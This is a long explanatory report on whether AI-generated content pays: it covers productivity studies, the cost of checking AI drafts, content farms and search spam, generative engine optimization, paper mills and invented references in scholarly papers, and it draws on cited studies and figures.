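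A 30% gain can still be worth a lot of money. Suppose a developer's work is worth $10,000 a month. If 30% more releases meant 30% more value, AI would add $3,000, as much as the content-farm owner in the earlier example would save on 150 articles at $20 each. But 30% more releases may add less than 30% more value. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had risen moderately but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. A growing share of new apps had hardly any users. Either the additional apps are poor, or people need time to discover them.

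### Work that only people can check

In most professional work, someone who knows enough to judge the draft has to read it. The Dutch hospital study and *GDPval* suggest that this check can use up all or most of the time the draft saves. Professionals also have strong reasons not to skip it, since courts have penalized lawyers for citing cases that a model invented.

Other studies are more favorable. Demirer and colleagues cite a review of research on coding, customer support, law, consulting and writing, in which most estimates of the productivity gain fall between 15% and 50%. Most of this research concerns early chatbots and code completion. The estimates account for any time participants spent checking, but people may check less in an experiment than they would if a client depended on the result.

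People who gain the most from an AI draft may be the least able to check it. In writing and customer support, less experienced workers tend to benefit most. But according to O'Reilly, Harvard Business School researchers gave 78 workers tasks outside their own field and found that AI helped less with some parts of the work than others. With AI, everyone was equally good at coming up with ideas, but workers whose skills were far from the task did 13% worse than specialists at carrying them out. These workers had a plausible plan from AI but lacked the judgment needed to follow it through.

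Surveys of workers suggest wider benefits. In a PwC survey of almost 50,000 workers, cited by Platformer, 92% of daily AI users reported a productivity benefit. But self-reports can be wrong, as in METR's first trial, where developers felt faster while working more slowly. People who find AI useful are also more likely to use it every day, so the survey cannot show how AI would affect everyone else.

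Niederhoffer and colleagues, from the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University, published the best-known survey of the opposite effect in Harvard Business Review in September 2025. They introduced the word "workslop" for AI-made work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Of 1,150 full-time US employees, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month. They spent almost two hours on average dealing with each case, and the researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee.

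These numbers depend on recipients guessing that a colleague had used AI and estimating from memory how long the problem had taken. The survey didn't compare this with the time people lost to colleagues' poor work before AI. BetterUp also sells coaching to employers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

Even at face value, the survey does not show that AI wastes more time than it saves. A cost of $186 a month for 40% of employees averages about $74 a month across all employees. At $40 an hour, AI would cover that cost by saving each employee just under two hours a month. The survey is better evidence for claim (c), that people who skip checks impose costs on others, than against a large total benefit for careful users.

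### What people ask chatbots to do

Workplace studies miss much of what people do with AI. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues used automated classifiers to sort more than a million conversations from consumer accounts by topic. By mid-2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work. About 29% of all messages were requests for practical guidance, such as tutoring or how-to advice, 24% were requests for information, 24% concerned writing, and about 4% concerned computer programming.

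Much of the writing needs little checking. About two-thirds of those messages asked ChatGPT to edit, criticize, translate or otherwise change text that the user had supplied. Someone who wrote a letter knows what it should say and can usually tell whether a shorter version still says it. (A translation into a language she cannot read is an exception.)

Two-thirds of 24% is 16% of all messages. With programming, where the user can often run the result, about 20% are fairly easy to check. The 24% that seek information often take a lot of effort to check, because the user would have to look up the answer elsewhere. The remaining 56% include both birthday present suggestions, where a mistake does little harm, and explanations, where a mistake may mislead a student who cannot recognize it. So the share of ordinary use that needs little checking could be anywhere from a fifth to about three-quarters.

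The topic of a message doesn't show whether the user checked the answer or how serious a mistake would have been. A question about a film's release date and one about a drug dose both count as seeking information. The figures also leave out business accounts, where errors may be more serious. They do show that much everyday use consists of tasks in which a careful person can benefit without much checking, and the verification-cost argument has little bearing on those tasks.

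## Do content farms and search spam profit from AI?

A content farm profits when a page earns more from advertising than it cost to make and promote. AI has brought the cost of making a page close to zero, so a farm can now profit from pages that few people visit. But the farm still has to find those visitors, and its competitors can make pages just as cheaply.

### How a content farm earns money

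The advertising measurement company DoubleVerify found an unusually clear example in early 2026. One group was running more than 200 sites that looked like independent lifestyle blogs, and it had left its prompts and code in the sites' JavaScript, where anyone could read them. Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), in *Inside an AI Slop Factory*, named the operation AutoBait and described how it worked. ("Slop" is a common word for low-quality AI-generated content.)

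The owner of such a network first acquires web addresses that already have a record with search engines. Many of AutoBait's addresses had carried legitimate content until their owners let the registration lapse, according to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026). One address was tied to a financial blogger who had died.

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) found signs that this practice is common. It identified 1,669 sites in Bing's search results that had mostly AI text and addresses dating from before 2023. A third of these addresses had been dormant or nearly empty before ChatGPT, compared with about 6% for other sites. One address had belonged to a nonprofit, the Center for Governmental Studies, and later carried generic posts on subjects from the weather to tattoos. Other owners imitate a known name. DoubleVerify investigated an earlier network that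 included a site with an address resembling that of the sports broadcaster ESPN.

Next, the owner has a model fill the sites. AutoBait used a template with blanks for the title, summary length and number of slides. The prompt asked for one "sign" or "warning" per slide, the most shocking first, and for pictures that looked like casual phone photos. Each slide cost 4 cents, so even an article with 56 slides cost less than $2.25. Hardly anyone seems to have read the results, which were often nonsensical.

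Visitors come from search results, from chatbots that link to the page, or from feeds such as Google Discover, which suggests articles to people who have not searched for anything. An owner can also buy visitors by advertising elsewhere, hoping to earn more from each one than the visit cost. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* describes networks that do this with suggestive pictures of AI-generated women. ("MFA" stands for "made for advertising".)

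Finally, the owner sells ad space on the pages through a service such as Google's AdSense, or through an exchange that auctions it automatically. An AutoBait slide could hold eight banners, which changed every few seconds. Companies may not know that their ads appear on these pages. In a study, He and Govindan found that sites made mostly of AI text tend to use entry-level advertising services and seldom link to subscription or donation pages (3.1%, compared with 8.6% of other sites). This suggests that they make their money from people who visit once.

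Some search spam earns money from paid links, without showing ads. He and Govindan found 32 identical-looking AI blogs, on topics such as jewelry and science, that linked to customers of a Russian network called SAPE. The customers pay for these links because links can raise a site's position in search results.

### How many visitors a page needs

A page breaks even when its advertising revenue equals its cost. The security company Recorded Future (2023) cites average AdSense revenue of $0.0008 to $0.020 per view. At these rates, an AutoBait article that cost $2.25 breaks even after between about 113 and 2,800 views.

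Plain text is much cheaper. At the prices in *VEX-Bench*, a model can write an article for about a cent. The publisher can earn that back from one view at the high rate or 13 views at the low rate.

Suppose the owner pays someone $20 an hour to check the drafts. In the better case from the earlier example of the careful writer, a check takes 10 minutes and nine drafts in ten pass, so each accepted article costs ($0.01 + $3.33)/0.9, or $3.71. In the worse case, a check takes 40 minutes and half the drafts pass.

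| Page | Cost | Views to break even at $0.020 | Views to break even at $0.0008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI text, unchecked | $0.01 | 1 | 13 |
| AI slideshow, unchecked | $2.25 | 113 | 2,800 |
| AI text, 10-minute check | $3.71 | 186 | 4,600 |
| Text by a freelancer | $20.00 | 1,000 | 25,000 |
| AI text, 40-minute check | $26.69 | 1,300 | 33,400 |

A page with 10,000 views earns $200 at the high rate, which easily pays for either check. A page with 50 views earns at most a dollar, so it can make money only if nobody checks it. Skipping the check therefore matters most to owners who publish huge numbers of pages with few readers each.

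He and Govindan found one such owner, or at least one AdSense account, behind 18 sites on narrow subjects such as eggs, with more than 290,000 posts in total. At a cent each, the posts would have cost about $2,900 to generate. Checking each one for 10 minutes would have raised the cost to more than $1 million and taken one person about 27 years of full-time work.

These sums leave out the cost of domains, hosting and bought visitors. If a visitor costs one cent and brings in a tenth of a cent, the owner loses money on every visit, however cheap the page was to make. But a slideshow probably earns more per visit than the AdSense average. Adalytics' *Does Forbes operate “made for advertising” pages and transact mis-declared ad inventory?* reports at least 201 ads in one reader's session with a 52-slide article on a Forbes subdomain, compared with 3 to 10 on an ordinary Forbes article.

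### How many AI sites there are

The available counts of AI content farms have risen quickly, although they measure different things. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*, report DoubleVerify's data on AI slop sites. There were more than five times as many of these sites in the second quarter of 2026 as a year before, and traffic to them was four times as high. Monthly ad requests from their pages rose from 184 million in January to 834 million in September.

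DoubleVerify sells a tool that keeps ads off such sites, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Better detection may also account for some of the growth. An ad request is a page's call for an ad to fill a space, and it may not lead to a paid ad. A slideshow can make hundreds of requests in one visit. At 200 requests per visit, 834 million requests would come from about 4 million visits.

If the number of sites grew fivefold and traffic fourfold, the average site lost about a fifth of its visitors. We would expect this when many people enter a business at once and compete for the same readers.

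NewsGuard counted 3,006 AI content farms in March 2026, according to *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues. The Decoder reports that the number had doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. NewsGuard finds the sites using its own analysts and a detector from Pangram Labs, and offers the results to advertisers. For its first count, in 2023, it searched for phrases that chatbots often produce, according to *The rise of AI-generated news websites* from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, so some of the growth since then may come from the change of method.

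The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has identified more than 15,000 AI news sites in French alone, five times NewsGuard's total. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports that Manach began in early 2024, when Google Alerts kept sending him to unfamiliar news sites whose journalists turned out not to exist. Many of the articles were translations or paraphrases of real journalists' work. Fewer than 300 operators run most of the sites, an average of more than 25 each, so the number of sites greatly overstates the number of people in the business.

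Surveys of the whole web find far more AI text, but much of it does not come from content farms. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for AI detectors' errors. They estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 27.5% on the sites with the fewest important links and 11.6% on the best-connected ones. The least-connected sites include dog-walking services and pizza restaurants, which may simply have had help with their websites.

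*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, found that the AI-written share of new English articles reached about half in early 2025 and was about the same a year later. Graphite suspects that publishers held back on AI articles because they did badly in search. The AI share of all text on the web can still rise, because new pages add to the ones already there.

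### How much of it people see

Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* covers the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms, collected in June 2025. It reports that AI had written 14% of the articles there, and only 7% of those ranked first.

Even these figures may be too high. In a separate test, Graphite's detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human-written articles and missed 0.6% of AI-written ones. If it made errors at the same rates here, the true shares were closer to 10% of all ranked articles and 3% of those in first place.

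Many articles in search results are older than ChatGPT, so AI's share would be lower there than among new articles even if Google treated all articles alike. The gap between 14% of search results and half of new articles therefore doesn't show that Google filters out most AI text. The difference in AI's share between first place and the other results is better evidence that AI articles do worse, but it doesn't show why, since they may be on newer sites with fewer links.

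Sites made mostly of AI text seem to rank more easily on Bing. In 2025, He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches, and for 43.8% of them at least one of the top ten results came from such a site. These sites had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for the others. The researchers used a conservative detector that misses text from many of the newest models, so the true share is probably higher.

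The gap between supply and attention is even wider on music services. Deezer, a streaming service, reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, typically bots playing the tracks to collect royalties. If that still holds, genuine plays of AI tracks could make up as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. But Deezer labels AI tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, so the figures don't show how many people would listen if it treated them like other music.

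AI text can win a large audience in the book market. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) found that books with substantial AI text sold weakly on average, although a minority sold very well. Their share of observed sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026, and near the end of that period they made up 31% of new entrants to the top 25. Some of their authors may have checked and revised the text carefully, so these sales may not all go to people who skip checks.

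### Google's rule against mass-produced pages

Google calls the mass production of search spam "scaled content abuse". In March 2024, it introduced rules against this and against buying expired domains to exploit their ranking. Google can rank offending sites lower or remove them from its results.

In April 2024, Google said its latest changes and earlier efforts had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%, but it did not publish the data behind this figure. Graphite's numbers show no clear effect. AI had written 12% of ranked articles in May 2024 and 14% in June 2025, although Graphite used different detectors in the two years. The share might have risen further without the rule, and no study has separated the rule's effect from that of other changes.

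Brown Brothers Media did very well on Google while publishing the kind of material the rule appears to cover. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) investigated the company for the technology site Futurism in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*. The company, run by Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown, bought established online publications and filled them with many thousands of AI-generated articles a month. The reporters found plagiarism and invented authors with false credentials. Former insiders told them that the company had dismissed a large share of its writers in 2024.

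In 2025, Brown Brothers Media claimed more than 50 million page views a month, a figure that outsiders can't easily verify. Most of the traffic seemed to come from Google. Three of the company's publications, *VegOut*, *Silicon Canals* and *Space Daily*, often appeared at the top of the "For You" page in Google News, with many slight variations on the same story.

When Futurism asked Google about this, Google gave a generic comment and seemed to take no lasting action. That appeared to change after the investigation came out on September 17, 2026. Less than two weeks later, the company Futurism investigated had stopped publishing, at least temporarily, according to Harrison Dupré and Christian's follow-up, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026).

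The case suggests that Google's rule can badly hurt a content farm, but that Google may not catch a large one until someone else has checked it. It also shows that such a business is vulnerable, because a single company supplied most of its readers.

### Pages written for chatbots

Some publishers now write pages for chatbots to find and cite, a practice called generative engine optimization (GEO). For example, a software company might publish a list of the ten best accounting programs and put its own first. When someone asks a chatbot which program to buy, it might find the list online and pass on the recommendation, so the company can gain a customer who never sees the page. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) mentions companies that promote AI-generated lists of this kind.

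Chatbots sometimes cite AI-generated pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked four chatbots 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Of the cited pages they could read, Pangram's detector classified about 16% as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Microsoft's Copilot, 14.7% for Google's Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

These shares may be too low, because the detector missed about 31% of articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-made. Graphite found a higher share, 18%, for both ChatGPT and Perplexity. But it counted only articles and lists, while Allaham and Diakopoulos also included pages such as government websites. Neither study shows how many of the AI-written pages were spam or how many were accurate.

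GEO suits companies with something to sell better than it suits content farms that sell advertising, because a reader who gets the answer from a chatbot has little reason to visit the page it cites. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) studied the AI-written answers that appear above Google's search results. Well over half of the pages cited in these answers carried display ads, and their publishers lose revenue when readers don't click through.

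Xu and colleagues also found that the cited sites were more credible than the ordinary results shown beside them. The search marketing writer Duane Forrester is more pessimistic, arguing in *The Web Is Eating Itself And Your Metrics Look Fine* (2026) that chatbots reward publishers for the content that is spoiling the chatbots' own sources. It is hard to tell from either source whether GEO is profitable, because a citation may not lead to a sale.

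### What content farms earn

AI content farms earn some advertising money. An analysis by two advertising industry groups and the company Fiducia, summarized in EMarketer's *AI slop exposes a blind spot in programmatic advertising* (2026), found that AI slop sites receive between 1.3% and 2.4% of advertisers' spending through automated auctions on the open web, as far as the analysis could measure it. Most of their visitors seem to be real people, since only 0.05% of the traffic came from bots or other fraud, compared with 0.32% on ordinary sites. Ads on the AI slop sites were also slightly more likely to be visible on the screen.

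This is the best evidence that content farms have customers, but only part of what advertisers spend becomes the farms' profit. Exchanges and other intermediaries take a share, and many owners have to pay to attract visitors. DoubleVerify told Digiday that one of the networks using "girlfriend ads" could bring in revenue in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, before paying for those ads.

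Brown Brothers Media, a large operator, claimed 50 million page views a month. At the AdSense rates above, those views would earn roughly $40,000 to $1 million. Generating 10,000 text articles would cost about $100, a tiny fraction of that amount. The company must have spent far more on buying the publications, but neither that price nor its actual advertising revenue is known.

Most of the sites in the counts may earn much less. He and Govindan found no clear source of income on 13.8% of the AI-dominated publishing sites in their Common Crawl sample, many of which looked like hobby projects, new launches or abandoned sites. The counts also include sites whose owners have yet to recover their costs, and some whose purpose is political. A new site costs so little that an owner can keep launching them even if only one in a hundred does well.

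AI has made it profitable to publish pages that would once have lost money, and a few operators have probably earned a lot from them. It is unknown whether the typical content farm earns more than it did before AI. Its costs have fallen, but the number of sites is growing faster than their traffic, so it may be losing much of the gain to competition.

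## Do paper mills and careless authors profit from AI?

Paper mills profit by selling publications to researchers, who usually want them for a job or a promotion and don't need them to be right. Mills were growing quickly before chatbots, when they still had to pay people to write. Part of what they sell is a way past editors and reviewers, which AI does not provide. AI may help mills less than it helps authors who can now have a chatbot write their papers instead of paying a mill.

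### What a paper mill sells

In *How criminal science publishing gangs damage the genesis of knowledge and technology*, Sabel and Seifert (2021) say that paper mills pay scientists to write papers, which customers buy to win promotions and look more credible.

Paper mills have customers because employers and funders judge researchers by how much they publish and where. An expert might need hours to judge a single paper, whereas anyone can count a candidate's publications in minutes. Counting avoids the work of checking, but it gives a hospital doctor with no time for research a reason to buy a paper. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of medical residents in southwest China in which 46.7% said they had bought or sold papers, let others write papers for them or written papers for others.

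*Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) notes, from an investigation of a Russian mill, that mills' prices can depend on a journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite its articles. In 2022, the journal *Science* reported that a Russian site was offering authorship of papers for up to $5,000. Scancar and colleagues cite estimates that mills earn tens of millions of dollars a year and have produced more than 400,000 suspected fake papers in 20 years. That is an average of about 20,000 papers a year, so an annual income of $30 million would come to $1,500 per paper. The true figure is probably lower, because mills have published far more papers in recent years than that average.

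To earn this money, a mill has to get its papers published. It can send the same manuscript to several journals at once. If each of ten journals has a 10% chance of accepting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Editors at the journals that don't publish it have wasted their time.

An accomplice inside the journal is more reliable. Richardson and colleagues flagged 45 editors at *PLOS ONE*, mostly because unusually many of the papers they accepted were later retracted or criticized by readers. They were 0.25% of the journal's editors and handled 1.3% of its articles, but 30.2% of its retracted ones. Some imbalance was inevitable because retractions were one of the grounds for flagging them, but 25 of the 45 had also written papers that *PLOS ONE* retracted.

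Other businesses act as brokers. One, called ARDA, guarantees publication in the journals listed on its website. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. When the index Scopus dropped a group of these journals, ARDA replaced them with others, presumably because many universities give credit only for papers in indexed journals. Many articles in ARDA's journals have nothing to do with the journal's subject. A journal on HIV/AIDS care, for instance, published one about roasting hazelnuts.

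### Growth before chatbots

Richardson and colleagues collected 32,786 suspected paper mill articles from lists compiled by experts. The number published each year had been doubling every 1.5 years, while the total number of scientific papers doubled every 15 years. At those rates, suspected mill articles would multiply by about 100 in a decade and all papers by 1.6. The researchers acknowledge that some of the rise may be due to growing attention to fraud, since the lists contain only what somebody has looked for and found.

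Most mill papers are probably still undetected. Richardson's team estimates there may be 100 times as many as it identified, according to The New York Times (2025). That would be about 3.3 million papers, eight times the 400,000 that Scancar and colleagues cite, so the industry's size is very uncertain.

The trend is clearer within cancer research. Scancar and colleagues trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of cancer papers, half of them retracted as paper-mill products and half presumed genuine. In tests on papers it had not seen, the model flagged 87% of the mill papers and wrongly flagged between 1% and 4% of the others. They then ran it on 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, and it flagged about 1% of those from the early 2000s and more than 15% of those from 2022. In the top tenth of journals by impact factor, it flagged over 10% of the 2022 papers.

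A flagged paper resembles known mill products but may still be honest work. If the error rates from the tests held for all cancer papers, the true share of mill papers in 2022 would be about 13% to 17%. But most of the papers presumed genuine came from elite journals or from countries with almost no known mill papers, so the model may make more mistakes on ordinary research.

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, too late to explain any of this growth. The number of flagged papers then dipped slightly in 2023 and 2024. Scancar and colleagues suggest that publishers may have begun to win against the mills, that mills may have used AI to move away from their old templates, or that the database had yet to list all the recent papers, which would lower the count even if nothing else had changed.

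### What AI saves a mill

Suppose a mill sells five places on a paper for $1,000 each, and used to pay a ghostwriter $200 to fill in a template. If a model does this for a dollar, the mill saves almost all of its writing cost, but that is only about 4% of its revenue. It still has to find customers and get the paper accepted. Singer (2025), in *Confronting the inevitable*, a letter responding to Richardson and colleagues, argues that the cost of one more fraudulent paper is falling toward zero while peer review remains expensive. That may be true of writing the manuscript, but a mill that bribes editors still has to pay them.

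AI may help mills more by making their papers harder to recognize. Mills used to reuse sentences and change only the names of genes or diseases, which is why the cancer screen could work from titles and abstracts alone. A model can write new text for every customer at almost no extra cost.

But the mills' customers can use the same models. A hospital resident who needs a publication can ask a chatbot for a manuscript instead of paying a mill $1,000. This should lower the price of manuscripts more than the price of guaranteed acceptance. If so, AI will hurt mills that only write papers, and brokers who sell acceptance will have most of the business. The available estimates of mill income are too rough to show whether this has happened.

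### Formulaic papers from open data

Open health databases offer another way to mass-produce papers. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) covers topics from diet to blood chemistry, and anyone can download most of the data. An author can choose one factor and one disease, test whether they are linked, and write up the result in a standard format. With 100 factors and 20 diseases, an author could write 2,000 such papers. Even if none of the links were real, about 100 would pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance.

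In PLOS Biology in 2025, Suchak and colleagues reported 341 papers of this kind. An average of four a year came out between 2014 and 2021, and 190 came out between January and early October 2024. When the researchers applied a standard correction for testing many links at once to 28 findings about depression, only 13 remained statistically significant.

They inferred that AI might be involved from the timing of the increase and from how easily software can automate such an analysis, but they did not measure AI use in individual papers. Paper mills, or authors copying a successful method by hand, could account for some of the increase.

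Maupin and colleagues found more than 400 papers, in 112 journals, that repeated an analysis already published from the same open data. They also had chatbots rewrite published papers, and the new versions passed plagiarism checks. This shows that AI can produce such copies, but not how many of the papers they found were written by AI.

In 2024, Haider and colleagues searched Google Scholar for phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "as of my last knowledge update". They found 139 papers that appeared to have been written with ChatGPT without disclosing it, more than half of them on health, the environment or computing. This method catches only people who did not read their own papers, and it would catch fewer today because newer models seldom produce these phrases.

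In a December 2025 paper in Science, Kusumegi and colleagues studied a much wider group of authors, using more than two million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review). They inferred AI use by comparing the words in abstracts written before ChatGPT with those in versions a model had rewritten, then looking for the same differences in later abstracts. Authors who adopted AI went on to post about a third more papers on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science. The increase was more than half on bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science).

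Quality is harder to measure, so the researchers used later publication in a journal as a rough guide. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers who take polished prose as a sign of careful work may therefore be misled. But the method can't distinguish people who had AI polish a finished draft from people who had it write the whole paper, so the study doesn't show how much of the extra output came from careless authors.

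### Invented references

A hallucinated reference is more direct evidence of a skipped check. The author can't have read a work that doesn't exist, and a quick search would usually have exposed the error. A typical article in PubMed Central, an archive of mostly peer-reviewed biomedical papers, cites about 50 works. If looking up each title takes a minute, the author can check the whole list in under an hour.

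*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit so far, covering 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The researchers searched for each cited title in two large databases, used a model to filter out entries that were not academic works, such as websites, and looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar. The share of references that could not be found, because of typing errors or obscure sources, was stable until late 2022. The researchers attributed any later rise to AI, so they can estimate how many references are invented without knowing exactly which ones.

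By this method, the four collections they studied gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year. The last two columns of this table compare the senior (last-named) authors of papers containing such references with those of similar papers:

| Collection | Invented references, August 2025 | Earlier publications, up to 2022 | Growth in output by 2025, relative to similar authors |
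|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 62% fewer | 1.93 times |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 63% fewer | 2.22 times |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 73% fewer | 3.13 times |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 27% fewer | 1.33 times |

Authors who cite invented works used to publish much less than their peers but had caught up by 2025. This fits the idea that people who skip checks gain the most output from AI. Part of the growth may reflect their career stage, because someone who had barely started publishing in 2022 would normally publish more by 2025. Zhao and colleagues also estimated AI use from the wording of arXiv abstracts rather than observing it directly. They found that fields with more signs of AI also had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44).

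Most of these references seem to come from careless authors. Zhao and colleagues found many papers with a few invented references each. If mills or fully automated papers were the main source, we would expect a small number of papers with largely invented bibliographies. In PubMed Central, the share of papers in which at least half the references could not be found rose by less than 0.02 percentage points.

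*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports a smaller audit by the news team of the journal Nature. The company Grounded AI ran its software on more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. The reporters then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and confirmed that 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist. That is about 1.6% of the full sample. At that rate, more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025 would contain such citations. The true share is probably higher, because several hundred lower-risk papers went unchecked and smaller publishers have less money for screening.

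The rate is higher at some computer science conferences. Naddaf and Quill cite an analysis of nearly 18,000 papers accepted at three of them, which found that the share with at least one potentially invented reference rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025.

The two audits' findings can both be true, though they seem to disagree about whether journals catch problem references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into print and found that 85% of the invented references survived, but they included only papers that journals accepted, not those that editors turned away. Grounded AI flags about ten times as many problem references in manuscripts submitted to publishers as in published work, which suggests that publishers stop most of them. One editor told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references.

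An invented reference doesn't prove an author checked nothing. A paper on dentistry's carbon emissions cited a garbled version of a real preprint by Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who looks for fabricated papers. One of its authors said the team had used ChatGPT to find possible sources and verified them all, but this one had slipped in during drafting. The journal corrected the reference. According to Springer Nature's head of research integrity, some authors can trace the fault to a tool such as translation software and show that the rest of the paper is sound, but more often invented references point to wider problems.

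### Are invented references disappearing?

On November 28, 2026, Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, listed an item in *Weekend reads* (2026) headlined "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". A Stanford study from the same month, Queen and Zou's *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), supports this, at least for the best models. It repeated a 2023 experiment in which researchers asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and then looked for every work it cited. With GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, 55% of the citations were fake. Recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, rarely invented any.

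Queen and Zou ran the test on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026 and class the old finding as "expired", meaning that the trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. Here that would be at most about 11% of citations. Some models still invent references, so the problem can persist among authors who use weaker models.

This is consistent with the rise Zhao and colleagues measured, because their data end in August 2025 and many of those papers were written with older models. The published literature will also improve more slowly than the models, because papers can take a year or more to appear and invented references already in print can mislead new authors. As Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Google Scholar creates an entry for a cited work even when it can't find the work. An invented paper can then collect citations,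 and a chatbot that searches the web may take it for a real one.

A real reference can still fail to support the claim it follows. Suppose an article cites a trial as evidence that a certain dose of a blood thinner is safe for people with kidney disease, but the trial excluded those people. Searching for the title would not reveal this, so somebody has to read the trial. If reading a source takes half an hour and searching for its title takes a minute, checking 50 references by reading them takes 25 hours instead of 50 minutes.

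Zhao and colleagues believe this misuse of real sources is more common than invented references, and harder to detect. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, found the same problem in search tools built for researchers, such as Elicit and Consensus. These tools almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers and check each citation with ordinary code, but they sometimes cite a paper for a claim it doesn't support.

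Better models therefore remove invented references, the error that took careful authors the least effort to catch. Editors also lose an easy way to spot careless authors, and arXiv's new one-year ban for unchecked AI output relies partly on invented references as evidence. A fall in fake references could mean that bibliographies are better or only that skipped checks are harder to detect.

### High writing costs as a filter

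Until recently, even a bad paper took a lot of effort to write. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that this effort served as a rough filter, because writing something plausible required expertise and time, and few people would put them into a worthless paper. Journals and peer review developed when that filter was already keeping out some bad papers. AI has weakened the filter without making papers much easier to check.

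Reviewers can then let through more bad work without getting worse at their job. Suppose they accept 60% of sound papers and 10% of unsound ones. If a field's journals receive 900 sound papers and 100 unsound ones, they publish 540 and 10, so less than 2% of published papers are unsound. If AI raises the number of unsound submissions to 900, the journals publish 90 of them, and the unsound share rises to 14%.

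This example assumes that reviewers can keep up. Ma points out that the time to check one paper, multiplied by the number of papers, can't exceed the time reviewers have. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting survey articles that had not passed peer review, because AI had made papers without new results so easy to write.

Ma doubts that better AI alone will solve the problem. A mill can keep using an unreliable model as long as journals and employers reward papers that merely look right. A better model also lets one person produce many more papers, while a better checker still has to work through each one. Ma would therefore make papers easier to check by having authors supply "blueprints" that map each claim to its evidence.

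The growth of paper mills before 2022 weakens this argument, because they had already got round the filter. They reused each template for many papers and passed the remaining cost on to their customers. The effort or expense of writing probably did more to stop individual authors, who had to write each paper from scratch or pay someone to do it, and AI has changed the most for them.

Some checks also get easier. Software can now look up a whole bibliography automatically, and Singer argues that the machines used for fraud can help detect it, for example by finding suspicious links between authors and editors. But Ma is mainly concerned with whether a paper's evidence supports its claims, and on that question cites tests in which automated checkers missed many significant errors.

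### What honest authors gain

The old filter also kept out good research. Scientists who write in a second language face an extra burden unrelated to the quality of their work. Amano and colleagues surveyed 908 environmental scientists in eight countries (PLOS Biology, 2023). Early in their careers, non-native English speakers needed up to 51% more time than native speakers to write a paper in English. They were also about 2.5 times as likely to have had a paper rejected because of the writing.

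Researchers who write English as a second language appear to gain the most output from AI. Kusumegi and colleagues found the largest increases, up to 89%, among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom write English as a second language. Names and addresses indicate language only roughly, and some of these researchers may also be under strong pressure to publish.

A biologist who has AI polish her own text can usually check the result with little effort, even if she could not have written it herself. She is more likely to miss errors when she asks AI to add background or sources she doesn't know.

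The research itself limits how much time a careful author can save with AI. Suppose a study takes 400 hours of laboratory work and 100 hours of writing. If AI halves the writing time, she saves 50 hours, or 10% of the total. An author who does no experiments and checks nothing can save nearly all of the time a paper used to take. The careful author may still contribute far more to science, but an employer who counts papers will not notice the difference.

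### Paper-mill studies in guidelines and policy

Papers produced to sell authorship can affect people who assume the findings are true. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis, posted on August 31, of nearly 2,000 papers, each with at least one author who listed the "Pharmakon Neuroscience Network" as an affiliation. No such group of scientists exists, and Retraction Watch had reported in 2022 that the network was a scheme for selling authorship. The analysis found that patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cite these papers.

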